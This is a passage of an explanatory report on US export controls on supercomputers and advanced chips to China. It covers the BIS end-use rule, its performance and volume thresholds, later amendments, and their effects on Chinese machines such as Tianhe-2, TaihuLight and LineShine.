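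### The Chinese response

CNN asked China's science ministry and internet regulator for comment, but neither had answered by the time CNN published, according to Underhill's *Alleged 10 Petabyte Data Theft From China's Tianjin Supercomputing Hub* (2026). On 10 April, Fliegerfaust found no warning on the centre's public notices page, but the latest entry there dated from June 2023, so the centre had apparently stopped using the page long before. According to 自由時報, Beijing never responds to reports of this kind, so its silence is about equally likely whether the files are real or fake.

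In September 2026 the Ministry of State Security described a similar theft in *国家安全部：一科研单位遭黑客入侵 大量重要数据被窃取*, a notice about outdated antivirus software. Its first example was a research organisation from which foreign hackers had stolen a large amount of important data and resold it. The ministry did not name the organisation or give a date, and it described an attack on an office system. The organisation could be the Tianjin centre or any of thousands of other institutes, so the notice does not confirm the Tianjin leak.

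### What genuine files would establish

If the samples are genuine, they show that a centre with thousands of civil clients also held material from weapons research. They would be stronger evidence of military use than the hypersonic example on the centre's website, because a damage study of a rocket launcher that Taiwan owns has no obvious civil purpose. They would also support the claim of "military simulation" that BIS added to its case against NUDT in 2019. The claim that civil and military aircraft makers shared the system would need more evidence, since only the seller names AVIC and COMAC.

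The munition report in the leaked files does not prove that the client ran the simulation on the Tianjin supercomputer. Proof would require a job record that matches the report. Experts cited by 自由時報 noticed the Windows operating system in the leaked screenshots, whereas the Tianjin centre's training course teaches supercomputer users to work in Linux. The screenshots may therefore show desktop computers connected to the centre's network, and the client could have simulated the munition elsewhere and stored the report in Tianjin. The simpler explanation is still that the client used the supercomputer.

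The samples provide hardly any support for the 2015 nuclear claim. Many of the documents date from 2024 and 2025, a decade after BIS described how TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 were believed to be used. Bunker-busting bombs can be conventional, and no reviewer described a calculation for a nuclear one. The seller advertised "fusion simulation", but laboratories simulate fusion for energy research as well as for warheads, and no reviewer reported seeing such a file. The low secrecy grade would also be consistent with nuclear designers using closed machines while less sensitive defence projects share a national centre.

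The samples also cannot show how much of the centre's work is military. They amount to less than a millionth of the claimed total, and the seller chose them to attract buyers. A hundred weapons files could come from one project that used the machine for a weekend. Estimating the military share would require accounting records that list each job's client, number of processors and running time. The centre probably has such records, because its training slides cover Slurm, a common scheduling program that can record these details. None have appeared, either from the centre or in the samples that reviewers described.

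## The 2022 rule on supercomputer end use

The Entity List restricts only buyers that BIS has named. In September 2022, suppliers still generally needed no licence to sell an unlisted Chinese university thousands of ordinary American server processors for building a supercomputer. BIS closed this route on 21 October 2022 with section 744.23 of the EAR. It is an end-use control, meaning the licence requirement depends on what the buyer will do with the goods, in this case build or run a supercomputer in China.

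### How section 744.23 works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* identifies goods by their codes on the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of items with technical controls. Its supercomputer paragraph covers chips under six codes, and computers, electronic assemblies and components under six, with several codes in both groups. Some of these codes include goods that a seller can normally ship to China without a licence, such as lesser chips under 3A991 and lesser computers under 4A994. The paragraph omits 3A090 and 4A090, which BIS created in 2022 for AI accelerators and the computers that contain them, presumably because a separate chip control already requires a licence to send them to China. The supercomputer paragraph therefore matters most for the ordinary processors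 and servers that the chip control does not cover.

The licence requirement applies when the seller has "knowledge" of the end use at the time of the sale. Under the EAR this includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. The end use can still be hard to judge for a supplier who provides a small part of a large machine, because the requirement depends on the power of the whole machine. A firm that sells 500 processors to a Chinese reseller may not know that another firm is supplying the next 5,000. BIS can remove the doubt by telling a company, individually or in a published notice, that a specific sale needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a supercomputer.

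The rule covers goods used to develop, produce, install, operate, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish a supercomputer. It also covers goods that go into a component for a supercomputer, or that a factory uses to make one. It sets no minimum quantity, so even a single replacement processor needs a licence. The rule applies regardless of when the owner installed the machine or where the other parts came from, so an American circuit board needs a licence even if the supercomputer otherwise contains only Chinese chips.

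In 2022 the rule applied to supercomputers in China. BIS extended it in 2023 to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This provision applies according to where the machine is located, so it does not cover a Chinese company's supercomputer in Malaysia.

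No licence exception is available for supercomputers. In an example from Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), a seller could ordinarily use an exception to send a chip to China as a spare part, but not if the part is for a supercomputer. The seller has to apply for a licence, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. BIS estimated that section 744.23 would produce five additional licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the chip control in the same rule. It apparently expected most sellers to give up the business rather than apply.

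### Civil science and BIS's reasons

The rule has no exception for civil science. When BIS reviews an application, it considers the technology level, the customer, the compliance plan and existing contracts. BIS might view a civilian customer more favourably than a military one, but the presumption of denial applies to both.

The main exception to the presumption of denial is based on nationality. BIS presumes approval if the end user has its headquarters in the United States or an allied country and no Chinese company owns a majority of it. If a German carmaker and a Chinese university each planned an identical 150-petaflop machine in Shanghai, BIS would presume approval for the carmaker's crash simulations and denial for the university's model of monsoon rain. BIS also reviews applications case by case if a foreign-made product performs the same function and needs no licence under the section.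 Read literally, this provision covers Chinese substitutes, so it could help American sellers as Chinese processors improve.

BIS justified the rule by writing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, analyse battlefield effects and speed up military planning. It also wrote that the types of computing facilities at organisations already on the Entity List "are used for designing stealth technologies, space planes, hypersonic missiles", as well as nuclear weapons. This wording is firmer than in 2015, when BIS wrote "believed", a word it kept when it restated the older claim in the same document. But the new statement was about types of facilities, and BIS cited no source for it and did not name a centre where such work had taken place.

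A better argument for controlling every large machine appears elsewhere in the rule, where BIS discusses American support for Chinese chip factories. BIS wrote that military-civil fusion makes it harder to tell which goods are for restricted uses. This is at least as true of supercomputers, because a job's purpose lies in input files that exporters never see. If sellers cannot tell a weapons calculation from a civil one, a control that requires them to know the purpose will fail, but one based on the machine's power will still work. Under such a control, however, a machine for the university's rainfall model needs the same licence as one for warhead simulations.

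### The legal threshold and the number of chips

Part 772 of the EAR defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a collective maximum theoretical capacity of at least 100 double-precision or 200 single-precision petaflops within an envelope of 41,600 cubic feet or less.

Sunway TaihuLight meets the rule's definition of a supercomputer because the threshold applies to theoretical peak performance, which is about 125 petaflops for that machine, rather than to its best Linpack result of 93. The threshold is well above the peaks of the two machines that BIS linked to nuclear weapons work in 2015, which were 4.7 petaflops for TianHe-1A and about 55 for the original Tianhe-2. Tianhe-2 passed the threshold, at about 101 petaflops, only after NUDT replaced its American coprocessors with Chinese ones. For the two machines in the 2015 claim, BIS relied on the Entity List, which applies regardless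 of speed.

The manufacturer's data sheet gives a theoretical speed for each chip, and dividing the threshold by it gives the number of chips needed. The A100 accelerator from the American company Nvidia performs 9.7 teraflops (10^12 operations a second) in double precision:

100,000 teraflops ÷ 9.7 teraflops ≈ 10,300 chips.

| Nvidia chip | Double precision (teraflops) | Chips for 100 petaflops | Single precision (teraflops) | Chips for 200 petaflops |
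|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 9.7 | 10,300 | 19.5 | 10,300 |
| H100, H200 | 34 | 2,900 | 67 | 3,000 |
| H20 | 1 | 100,000 | 44 | 4,500 |
| B300 | about 1.25 | 80,000 | about 75 | 2,700 |

For the A100 and H100, it takes nearly the same number of chips to reach either limit, because these chips are about twice as fast in single precision as in double. They also have units for multiplying matrices, which roughly double their double-precision speed, to 19.5 and 67 teraflops. The definition refers to the maximum capacity, so the higher figures probably apply. If so, about 5,100 A100s or 1,500 H100s are enough to reach the limit.

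The newer B300 shows why the rule has a single-precision limit. Nvidia designed this chip for AI and gave it very little double-precision hardware. A cluster of 3,000 has less than 4 petaflops of double-precision capacity and would be a poor choice for most weapons simulation, but its 225 petaflops of single-precision capacity make it a supercomputer under the rule. The definition does not count the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic that AI companies mainly buy such chips for.

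With the H20, billions of dollars came to depend on this detail. Nvidia built the chip for Chinese customers and kept it below the limits of the chip control, so a single H20 needed no licence. But about 4,500 of them in one hall count as a supercomputer under the rule, and a supplier who knew of such a plan did need a licence. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence for all H20 sales to China, citing the risk that the chips would go into a supercomputer there. The supercomputer rule, which BIS had justified largely by pointing to weapons simulation, thus became a ground for controlling a chip that is nearly useless for double-precision work.

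### The volume limit

An envelope of 41,600 cubic feet is about 1,180 cubic metres. A note to the definition includes an example rack of 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, or 104 cubic feet. The envelope can hold 400 such racks, on 6,400 square feet of floor (about 600 square metres). Under the note, the envelope may also include empty space between racks and, if a system occupies several floors, the adjacent floors.

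The limit is in effect a limit on density. Reaching 100 petaflops with 400 racks requires 250 teraflops per rack. BIS did not explain the figure in its overview of the rule, but it probably wanted to exclude large halls of ordinary servers, which have a high combined speed on paper but do not work together on one problem. This distinction becomes less clear as chips improve. One server with eight H100s provides 272 teraflops, so a hall with one such server in each rack is dense enough.

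The definition is harder to apply to machines spread over several buildings. If a centre puts 60 petaflops in each of two buildings half a kilometre apart and connects them with optical fibre, their collective capacity is 120 petaflops, but any envelope containing both buildings is far larger than 41,600 cubic feet. On a literal reading, the definition covers neither the individual buildings nor the two combined.

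How much performance the owner would lose depends on the program. The flow simulation described earlier, with 10^11 cells and a running time of 2.3 days, takes about 0.2 seconds per time step. If the cells form a cube and each building computes half of it, about 21.5 million cells lie along the dividing surface. Each cell has five values of 8 bytes, and a solver might need three layers of cells from the other side, so each building would send about 2.6 gigabytes per step. Five commercial links of 400 gigabits a second could transfer this in about a hundredth of a second, roughly 5 per cent of the time step. The signal's travel time through the fibre, a few millionths of a second, hardly matters unless the program waits for thousands of separate messages in every step. A program that solves one dense system of equations, as in radar scattering, would slow down more because every unknown affects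 all the others.

Splitting a machine just above the threshold is therefore a feasible way around the definition, but splitting an exascale machine would be awkward because it would take at least eleven halls to keep each below 100 petaflops. BIS could also step in by sending the supplier a notice, which it can do if there is an unacceptable risk, even without proof that the finished machine meets the definition.

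### The measure of 2006

The United States used a different yardstick when it controlled computers as finished products. Until 2006 it rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit in the Senate committee's question of 2000. In April 2006 BIS replaced this with adjusted peak performance:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is the peak rate of each processor in floating-point arithmetic of 64 bits or more, and W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which have special hardware for long arrays of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops. Vector processors got three times the weight because they tended to come closer to their theoretical speed on scientific programs. The 2006 threshold for computers on the control list was 0.75 weighted teraflops, and BIS has raised it several times since.

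With the lower weight, one H100 scores 34 × 0.3 = 10.2, nearly 14 times the original threshold, while one B300 scores only about 0.38, or half the threshold. A government that still used the 2006 measure and threshold would have controlled the H100, a chip from 2022, but not the B300, a much better AI chip.

The older measure suits a concern about physical simulation because it counts only the arithmetic that most simulations need. The single-precision limit that BIS added in 2022 extended the definition to AI clusters, in line with its stated concern about military AI. But BIS also dropped the weighting, so the definition no longer distinguishes processors that run simulations well from those that spend most of their time waiting for data. The object of the control changed too. In 2006 the exporter calculated the performance of the computer it was selling, whereas under section 744.23 the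 exporter of a part must consider a machine that somebody else will assemble.

### Foreign-made parts and footnote 4

BIS controls foreign-made chips and computers through three foreign direct product rules, including the footnote 4 rule. All three require a link to American technology, and each adds different conditions. The link can be as indirect as a major piece of equipment in the factory that made the item.

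| Rule | Additional condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote 4, § 734.9(e) | An organisation with this mark on the Entity List is involved in the transaction | A Taiwanese-made processor for an office server at the Wuxi centre |
| Supercomputer rule, § 734.9(i) | The item is for a supercomputer in China | The same processor for a 150-petaflop machine at an unlisted university |
| Advanced computing rule, § 734.9(h) | The item reaches the performance limits of the chip control and is going to a covered destination | A Taiwanese-made AI accelerator for a Chinese cloud company |

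All 16 organisations from the 2015, 2019 and 2021 listing rounds have footnote 4, so the footnote overlaps with the supercomputer rule for large machines at national centres. It also affects cases outside that rule, such as smaller computers and chip designers like Phytium, whose processors may go into office machines.

In 2022 BIS gave footnote 4 to 28 organisations, but not to the nuclear weapons academy CAEP or the ten affiliates that BIS had listed in 2020. It chose the 28 from entries of 2015 to 2021, which explains why CAEP, listed in 1997, was left out, but not why the affiliates were. BIS probably did not rank organisations by how close they are to nuclear weapons. Supplying CAEP and its affiliates with anything American still required a licence. However, a foreign-made server processor that was controlled when destined for the Zhengzhou centre could still fall outside US control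 when destined for one of their smaller computers.

In October 2023 BIS applied footnote 4 to two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, need a licence to send chips to any of them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

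### Changes from 2023 to 2025

The revisions that took effect on 17 November 2023 also required a licence for advanced computing items, including AI accelerators, going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country, even if the company's data centre is in Malaysia. A Chinese firm could still equip a supercomputer in Malaysia with ordinary server processors, because the supercomputer paragraph continued to depend on the supercomputer's location.

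In December 2024 and January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was mainly concerned with how chips reach Chinese customers, a problem illustrated by Phytium's dealings with TSMC through Alchip. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added foreign direct product rules. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that foundries and chip packagers should make. These companies have to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise.

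The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader and would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that this announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought the finding would have little practical effect but had added to the confusion. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to confirm that Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still needed licences, as they had since November 2023.

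### H200 sales to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in China. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 by moving the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. A 25 per cent tariff began the same day. The tariff would presumably apply to chips made in Taiwan, because they must enter the United States for laboratory testing before going on to China, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

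The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia sold a million H200s for use there, it could send up to 500,000 to China, enough for about 170 machines at the 100-petaflop threshold even without counting the chips' matrix units. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

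The H200 policy also requires that the end-use and end-user controls do not prohibit the sale, so section 744.23 still applies. A Chinese company that puts 3,000 H200s into one hall has built a supercomputer under the rule's definition, even if it only trains a chatbot. The ordinary processors in its servers fall under the supercomputer paragraph, whatever BIS decides about the accelerators. An exporter who sells H200s for large AI clusters therefore has to address both controls in its application.

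The choice of chip is somewhat odd if the aim is to prevent weapons simulation. The H200 reaches 34 teraflops in double precision, or 67 with its matrix units, compared with just over one for the newer B300. Software can emulate some of the missing precision on a B300, but engineers simulating hot plasma or hypersonic flow would normally prefer the H200. BIS's chip control ranks accelerators by a score that favours fast low-precision arithmetic, which makes the H200 the less sensitive product.

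### Remote access from November 2026

Users in China can rent computing power from data centres abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS departed from this position on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule adds section 744.24, which requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country.

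The threshold is a total processing performance, or TPP, of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. About 760 H100s therefore reach the threshold, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA cites. Together they perform about 26 petaflops in double precision, or 51 with their matrix units. A Chinese company thus reaches the limit for renting abroad with far fewer H100s than it takes to make a supercomputer in China.

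BIS also avoided the weakness of the volume limit by counting "linked data centers" together. These are facilities that share resources and workloads over a network as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Two buildings half a kilometre apart would count as one if they ran a simulation jointly. The control also applies after the sale. If a data centre in Brazil starts renting such capacity to a Chinese company two years after buying its chips, it then needs a licence, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

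Section 744.24 is milder than the supercomputer rule in two respects. BIS reviews applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show users of shops and social media. BIS has been willing, then, to exempt a civilian use by name when it considered the risk low enough. Its summary of the rule includes no such exemption for research.

Section 744.24 also targets AI more than simulation. It covers accelerators and the computers that contain them, but not machines built only from ordinary processors. A Chinese institute could rent time on a large foreign machine without accelerators to run a flow simulation, and section 744.24 would not apply, even though section 744.23 would treat the same machine as a supercomputer if it were in China.

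The rule's political and legal basis is shaky. BIS described it as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked that authority. Throughout these changes, BIS has kept a presumption of denial for most supercomputers in China. None of the four main changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule concerns the definition of a supercomputer. They include the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule and new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

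### Megaspeed and the missing footnote

A few days later BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, and six related companies. Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. BIS cited a significant risk that the seven would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. It did not claim that they had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out. Licence applications for all seven face a presumption of denial, but none of the entries has footnote 4.

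Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, argued that this omission left the listing with essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* gave a convincing reply. The advanced computing rule now applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in its November amendments, so an Nvidia accelerator from Taiwan is already subject to the EAR. Because Megaspeed's entry requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR, BIS would presumably refuse the sale even without footnote 4.

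McGuire's argument is stronger for cheaper equipment. Without a footnote 4 designation, Megaspeed may still be able to buy some foreign-made networking chips and slower graphics processors that fall outside the EAR. A data centre needs these parts too, and BIS has not said whether it left them out on purpose.

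## What the listings and the 2022 rule changed

### The refused chips for Tianhe-2

NUDT had planned to replace the American coprocessors in Tianhe-2 with Intel's next generation, Knights Landing. It aimed to have the world's first computer above 100 petaflops in 2016, according to TOP500. The Commerce Department told Intel in August 2014 that it needed a licence to ship such chips for certain Chinese supercomputer projects, then refused Intel's application, according to eWeek and an Intel statement on the reference site WikiChip. Intel's direct customer was Inspur, which BIS did not list until 2023. Intel thus faced the licence requirement about six months before the February 2015 listing extended it to every supplier.

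NUDT's replacement was an accelerator of its own, the Matrix-2000. HPCwire (2017) published an account of it by Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist and co-founder of the TOP500, who had attended its presentation in Guangzhou. Each chip has 128 cores that perform 16 double-precision operations per cycle at 1.2 billion cycles per second:

128 × 16 × 1.2 × 10^9 ≈ 2.46 teraflops.

NUDT planned to install 35,584 Matrix-2000 chips, which would supply about 87.5 of the machine's planned 95 petaflops. The same number of older Intel processors stayed in the machine to supply the other 7.5. The finished machine reached about 101 petaflops. Dongarra judged the Matrix-2000 to be at about the level of Knights Landing and called it an impressive result for two years' work. But *International HPC Activities*, his slides from September 2016, gives Knights Landing a peak of up to 3.46 teraflops,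 so the Chinese chip's peak was almost 30 per cent lower. NUDT told him that a Chinese factory had made the chip, but did not want the manufacturing process disclosed.

Lu Yutong, the director of the Guangzhou centre, presented the Tianhe-2 upgrade at a conference in Frankfurt in 2015, and her team hoped to finish it in 2016. In September 2017 it was only a quarter complete. The refusal therefore seems to have delayed the upgrade by at least a year, although an upgrade with Intel chips might also have been late.

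It is less clear whether the refusal also created the Matrix-2000. The trade publication The Next Platform wrote in *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* that the chip existed because the US government had halted Intel's shipments. According to WikiChip, however, NUDT was already planning it before the ban. Lu's presentation supports WikiChip's account, because it included most of the finished chip's features only about a year after the notice to Intel, and a new processor usually takes longer than that to design. The refusal probably made an existing NUDT project essential.

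### Sunway TaihuLight

TaihuLight reached 93 petaflops in June 2016 with a Chinese processor, the SW26010, made on a 28-nanometre process. Nanometre figures name generations of chip manufacturing, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation. According to The Next Platform's *Rise of China, Real-World Benchmarks Top Supercomputing Agenda*, the chip's size and speed were modest by American standards.

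TaihuLight should not be credited to the listings. Its predecessor, Sunway BlueLight, had been running in Jinan since 2011 on a 16-core chip from the same family, and a national research programme for chips and basic software supported the SW26010. BIS did not list the Wuxi centre or the chip's designer until 2021. Feldman (2016) wrote in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* that the US embargo had prompted a more concerted Chinese effort to make such chips, but had probably not affected TaihuLight's timetable.

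The Intel refusal denied China as a whole little. In the year Tianhe-2 was supposed to pass 100 petaflops, China got another machine, TaihuLight, with a peak of 125 petaflops.

The Chinese chip could perform about 22 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, compared with about 7 for Knights Landing, so many programs left it idle while data loaded. On HPCG, a memory-heavy benchmark, TaihuLight reached 0.3 per cent of its peak. Existing programs ran poorly on the chip until somebody rewrote them. According to Dongarra, one team of ten people expanded 20,000 lines of a climate model to 100,000.

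### The exascale machines

China's next two record machines never appeared on the TOP500. TechRadar's *China may be secretly sitting on the two most powerful supercomputers* reported that Sunway OceanLight, at the Wuxi centre, reached 1.3 exaflops on Linpack by March 2021, and that NUDT's Tianhe-3 achieved almost the same. Both figures come from a single unnamed source of The Next Platform. The machines do exist, because scientists described work on them in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, according to Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online*. But a prize paper reports the speed of one scientific program rather than a Linpack result.

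If the March 2021 date is right, the listing of the Wuxi centre a month later cannot have delayed OceanLight. Export restrictions are more likely to have delayed Tianhe-3. NUDT had been under restrictions since 2015 and, according to Tom's Hardware, had originally planned the machine for 2019. But even a late Tianhe-3 may have come before Frontier, the first American exascale machine, which did not enter the TOP500 until 2022.

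Neither builder seems to have needed a radically new chip. The Next Platform described the new Sunway processor as a fairly modest change to the SW26010. According to a Chinese procurement notice it quoted, the new Tianhe generation uses a processor called MT3000, and only the Tianjin centre could offer computing time on it. Press accounts differ on whether Tianhe Xingyi, a system announced in Guangzhou with a claimed peak of 1.7 exaflops, is the same design as Tianhe-3. According to Notebookcheck, Dongarra has counted at least three unreported exascale machines.

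*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (April 2026), a paper on AI models of atomic forces, describes another machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which has 5,632 nodes with eight GPU-type accelerators each. To reach one exaflop in double precision, the machine would need about 22 teraflops from each accelerator, slightly more than Nvidia's A100 delivers with its matrix units. The paper calls the machine exascale but doesn't give a Linpack result or name the chipmakers.

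LineShine, which the Shenzhen centre put on the TOP500 in June 2026, is by far the best-documented Chinese system. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists a peak speed of 2.736 exaflops and a measured speed of 2.198. The system debuted in first place and was still there in November. After a visit, Dongarra reported in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) that hardware development began in 2023. By then BIS had listed the Shenzhen centre, given it a footnote 4 designation and introduced the supercomputer rule, so the whole project took place under the full set of controls.

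| Machine | Main chip and process | Speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2, 2013 | Intel coprocessors | 33.86 petaflops on Linpack | Measured, on the TOP500 |
| TaihuLight, 2016 | SW26010, 28 nanometres | 93 petaflops on Linpack | Measured, on the TOP500 |
| Tianhe-2A, late 2017 plan | Matrix-2000, process undisclosed | 95 petaflops peak | Calculated from the design |
| OceanLight, 2021 | Successor to the SW26010, process unconfirmed | 1.3 exaflops on Linpack | One unnamed source |
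| Tianhe-3, about 2021 | NUDT design, process unconfirmed | About 1.3 exaflops on Linpack | One unnamed source |
| New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, by 2026 | Makers and process undisclosed | "Exascale" | Description by users |
| LineShine, 2026 | LX2, process undisclosed | 2.198 exaflops on Linpack | Measured, on the TOP500 |

### Who made LineShine's processor

LineShine has no separate accelerators. Its 45,360 LX2 processors have built-in units for matrix arithmetic and each reach 60.3 teraflops in double precision, about 10 per cent less than Nvidia's 2022 H100 reaches with its matrix units. Dongarra could not establish who manufactures the LX2 or with what process. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that the consultancy Jon Peddie Research attributes the chip to Huawei. The article suggests that SMIC, China's leading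 chip manufacturer, made it with a 7-nanometre-class process, but bases this only on ruling out the alternatives.

The secrecy has an obvious motive. The foreign direct product rules can cover even a chip made in a Chinese factory if the factory uses American equipment. A manufacturer that acknowledged making the LX2 could therefore be admitting that it broke US law, and could face tighter controls on its own supplies.

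Who made the chip matters a great deal for judging the controls. LineShine is a success for Chinese industry if SMIC made it, and a case of evasion if a foreign manufacturer did. Even if SMIC made it, that wouldn't prove that China can produce such chips in the quantities AI companies want. LineShine needed 90,720 working computing dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with two in each LX2. Even if a factory got only 20 from each silicon wafer, a very poor result, it would need about 4,500 wafers, which a large factory processes in a few days.

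The state newspaper Global Times called LineShine fully domestic in *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world*. This is slightly exaggerated, because its LX2 processor uses an instruction set licensed from the British company Arm (World Trade Scanner, *China’s LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*).

### Sugon, Hygon and Phytium

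Of the three exascale projects Dongarra described in 2017, only Sugon's depended on an American design. Its chip affiliate had used the AMD licence to produce the Dhyana, a variant of AMD's EPYC server processor. Gong (2019) reported for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, in *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations*, that the Dhyana powered a Sugon machine that ranked 43rd in the world. After the June 2019 listings, AMD needed an export licence to supply Sugon and its affiliates with more technology.

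The listing could stop AMD from delivering newer designs, but it could not take back those already delivered. Little was heard of Sugon's exascale project afterwards. The two projects using domestic chips reportedly reached exascale around 2021, while Notebookcheck reported only talk of a 2-exaflop machine with Hygon processors. The machine in the April 2026 paper could be the Sugon design, because the paper describes 64-bit processors from the same family as x86, but that description would also fit an Intel or AMD processor.

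This comparison is perhaps the best available evidence that a listing delayed a supercomputer, since the dependent project, Sugon's, fell behind the independent ones. But it covers only three projects, and Sugon might have been the slowest even without the listing.

For Phytium, the 2021 listing mattered less than footnote 4, which from October 2022 also required a licence for TSMC to make the company's chips. Losing TSMC would force Phytium to use a Chinese factory with older equipment or stop making its better chips. The damage should be visible in its sales of recent models after 2022. Total shipments would be a poor measure, because Chinese government offices may keep buying Phytium processors even if their quality falls. Caixin attributed the sharp rise in shipments in 2020 to domestic demand for chips to replace imported ones.

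### Self-reliance or delay?

Many commentators believe that the controls mainly led China to do without American chips. In his 2016 slides, Dongarra summarised the Chinese response to the 2015 action as "Anything but from the US" and noted that China's next exascale system was to use no US chips. Ten years later he still held that US limits had caused China to invest in its own designs. In Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), a sceptic, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, said China wanted to convince the world that export controls were useless "by hoping we ignore the details".

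The two positions are partly compatible, since China could have become self-reliant sooner and still paid more for worse machines. Evidence that a control hastened self-reliance has to come from a project that would otherwise have bought American parts. Tianhe-2 qualifies because NUDT had chosen Intel's chips, but TaihuLight does not. LineShine is harder to judge. Its chief designer is Lu Yutong, who now directs both the Shenzhen and Guangzhou centres, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Her experience of replacing Intel's parts in Guangzhou probably helped. But China had also promised to spend $150 billion over ten years on its chip industry, and it might have wanted a machine like LineShine even if Intel and Nvidia had been free to sell.

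The cost to US companies is real but difficult to measure. O'Keeffe named AMD, Intel and Nvidia as suppliers that the Sugon listing would affect. Dongarra's slides show that American brands were common among China's 100 fastest computers in 2013, but in 2015 Sugon, Lenovo and Inspur supplied 91 of the 100, and IBM and HP only three. The February 2015 listing covered four organisations and can't have caused most of that change. Lenovo had also bought IBM's x86 server business in 2014, and Chinese brands often put Intel processors in their machines. Intel had sold its chips for Tianhe-2 at a discount of nearly 70 per cent, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*, so the profit it lost on the upgrade may have been small. A proper estimate would compare American sales to listed Chinese centres with sales to similar unlisted ones over the same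 years.

Other evidence besides Tianhe-2 also points to delay. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* mentions a Chinese programme to deliver a 20-exaflop supercomputer by 2025. The fastest Chinese machine known in November 2026 reaches about a ninth of that speed on Linpack. The project may have failed or fallen far behind schedule, the machine may exist in secret, or the target may have referred to lower precision. NUDT's purchases under an alias and listed universities' small orders for Nvidia chips also suggest that Chinese buyers still wanted American products enough to go to some trouble to get them.

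Energy efficiency is a rough measure of chip quality. In June 2016 TaihuLight delivered 6.0 gigaflops per watt, more than twice as much as any other machine in the world's top ten, partly because it had relatively little memory, as Feldman pointed out. LineShine delivers 52.1 gigaflops per watt, while El Capitan, which is about two years older, delivers 60.9. China's leading machine was clearly the most efficient in 2016 but is now somewhat less efficient than its American rival.

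This efficiency gap is unlikely to deter a government that wants an exascale computer, because the extra electricity costs little. At El Capitan's efficiency, LineShine would need about 36 megawatts instead of 42. Over a year at full load, the difference is some 54 million kilowatt-hours, or about $4 million at an assumed 8 cents each.

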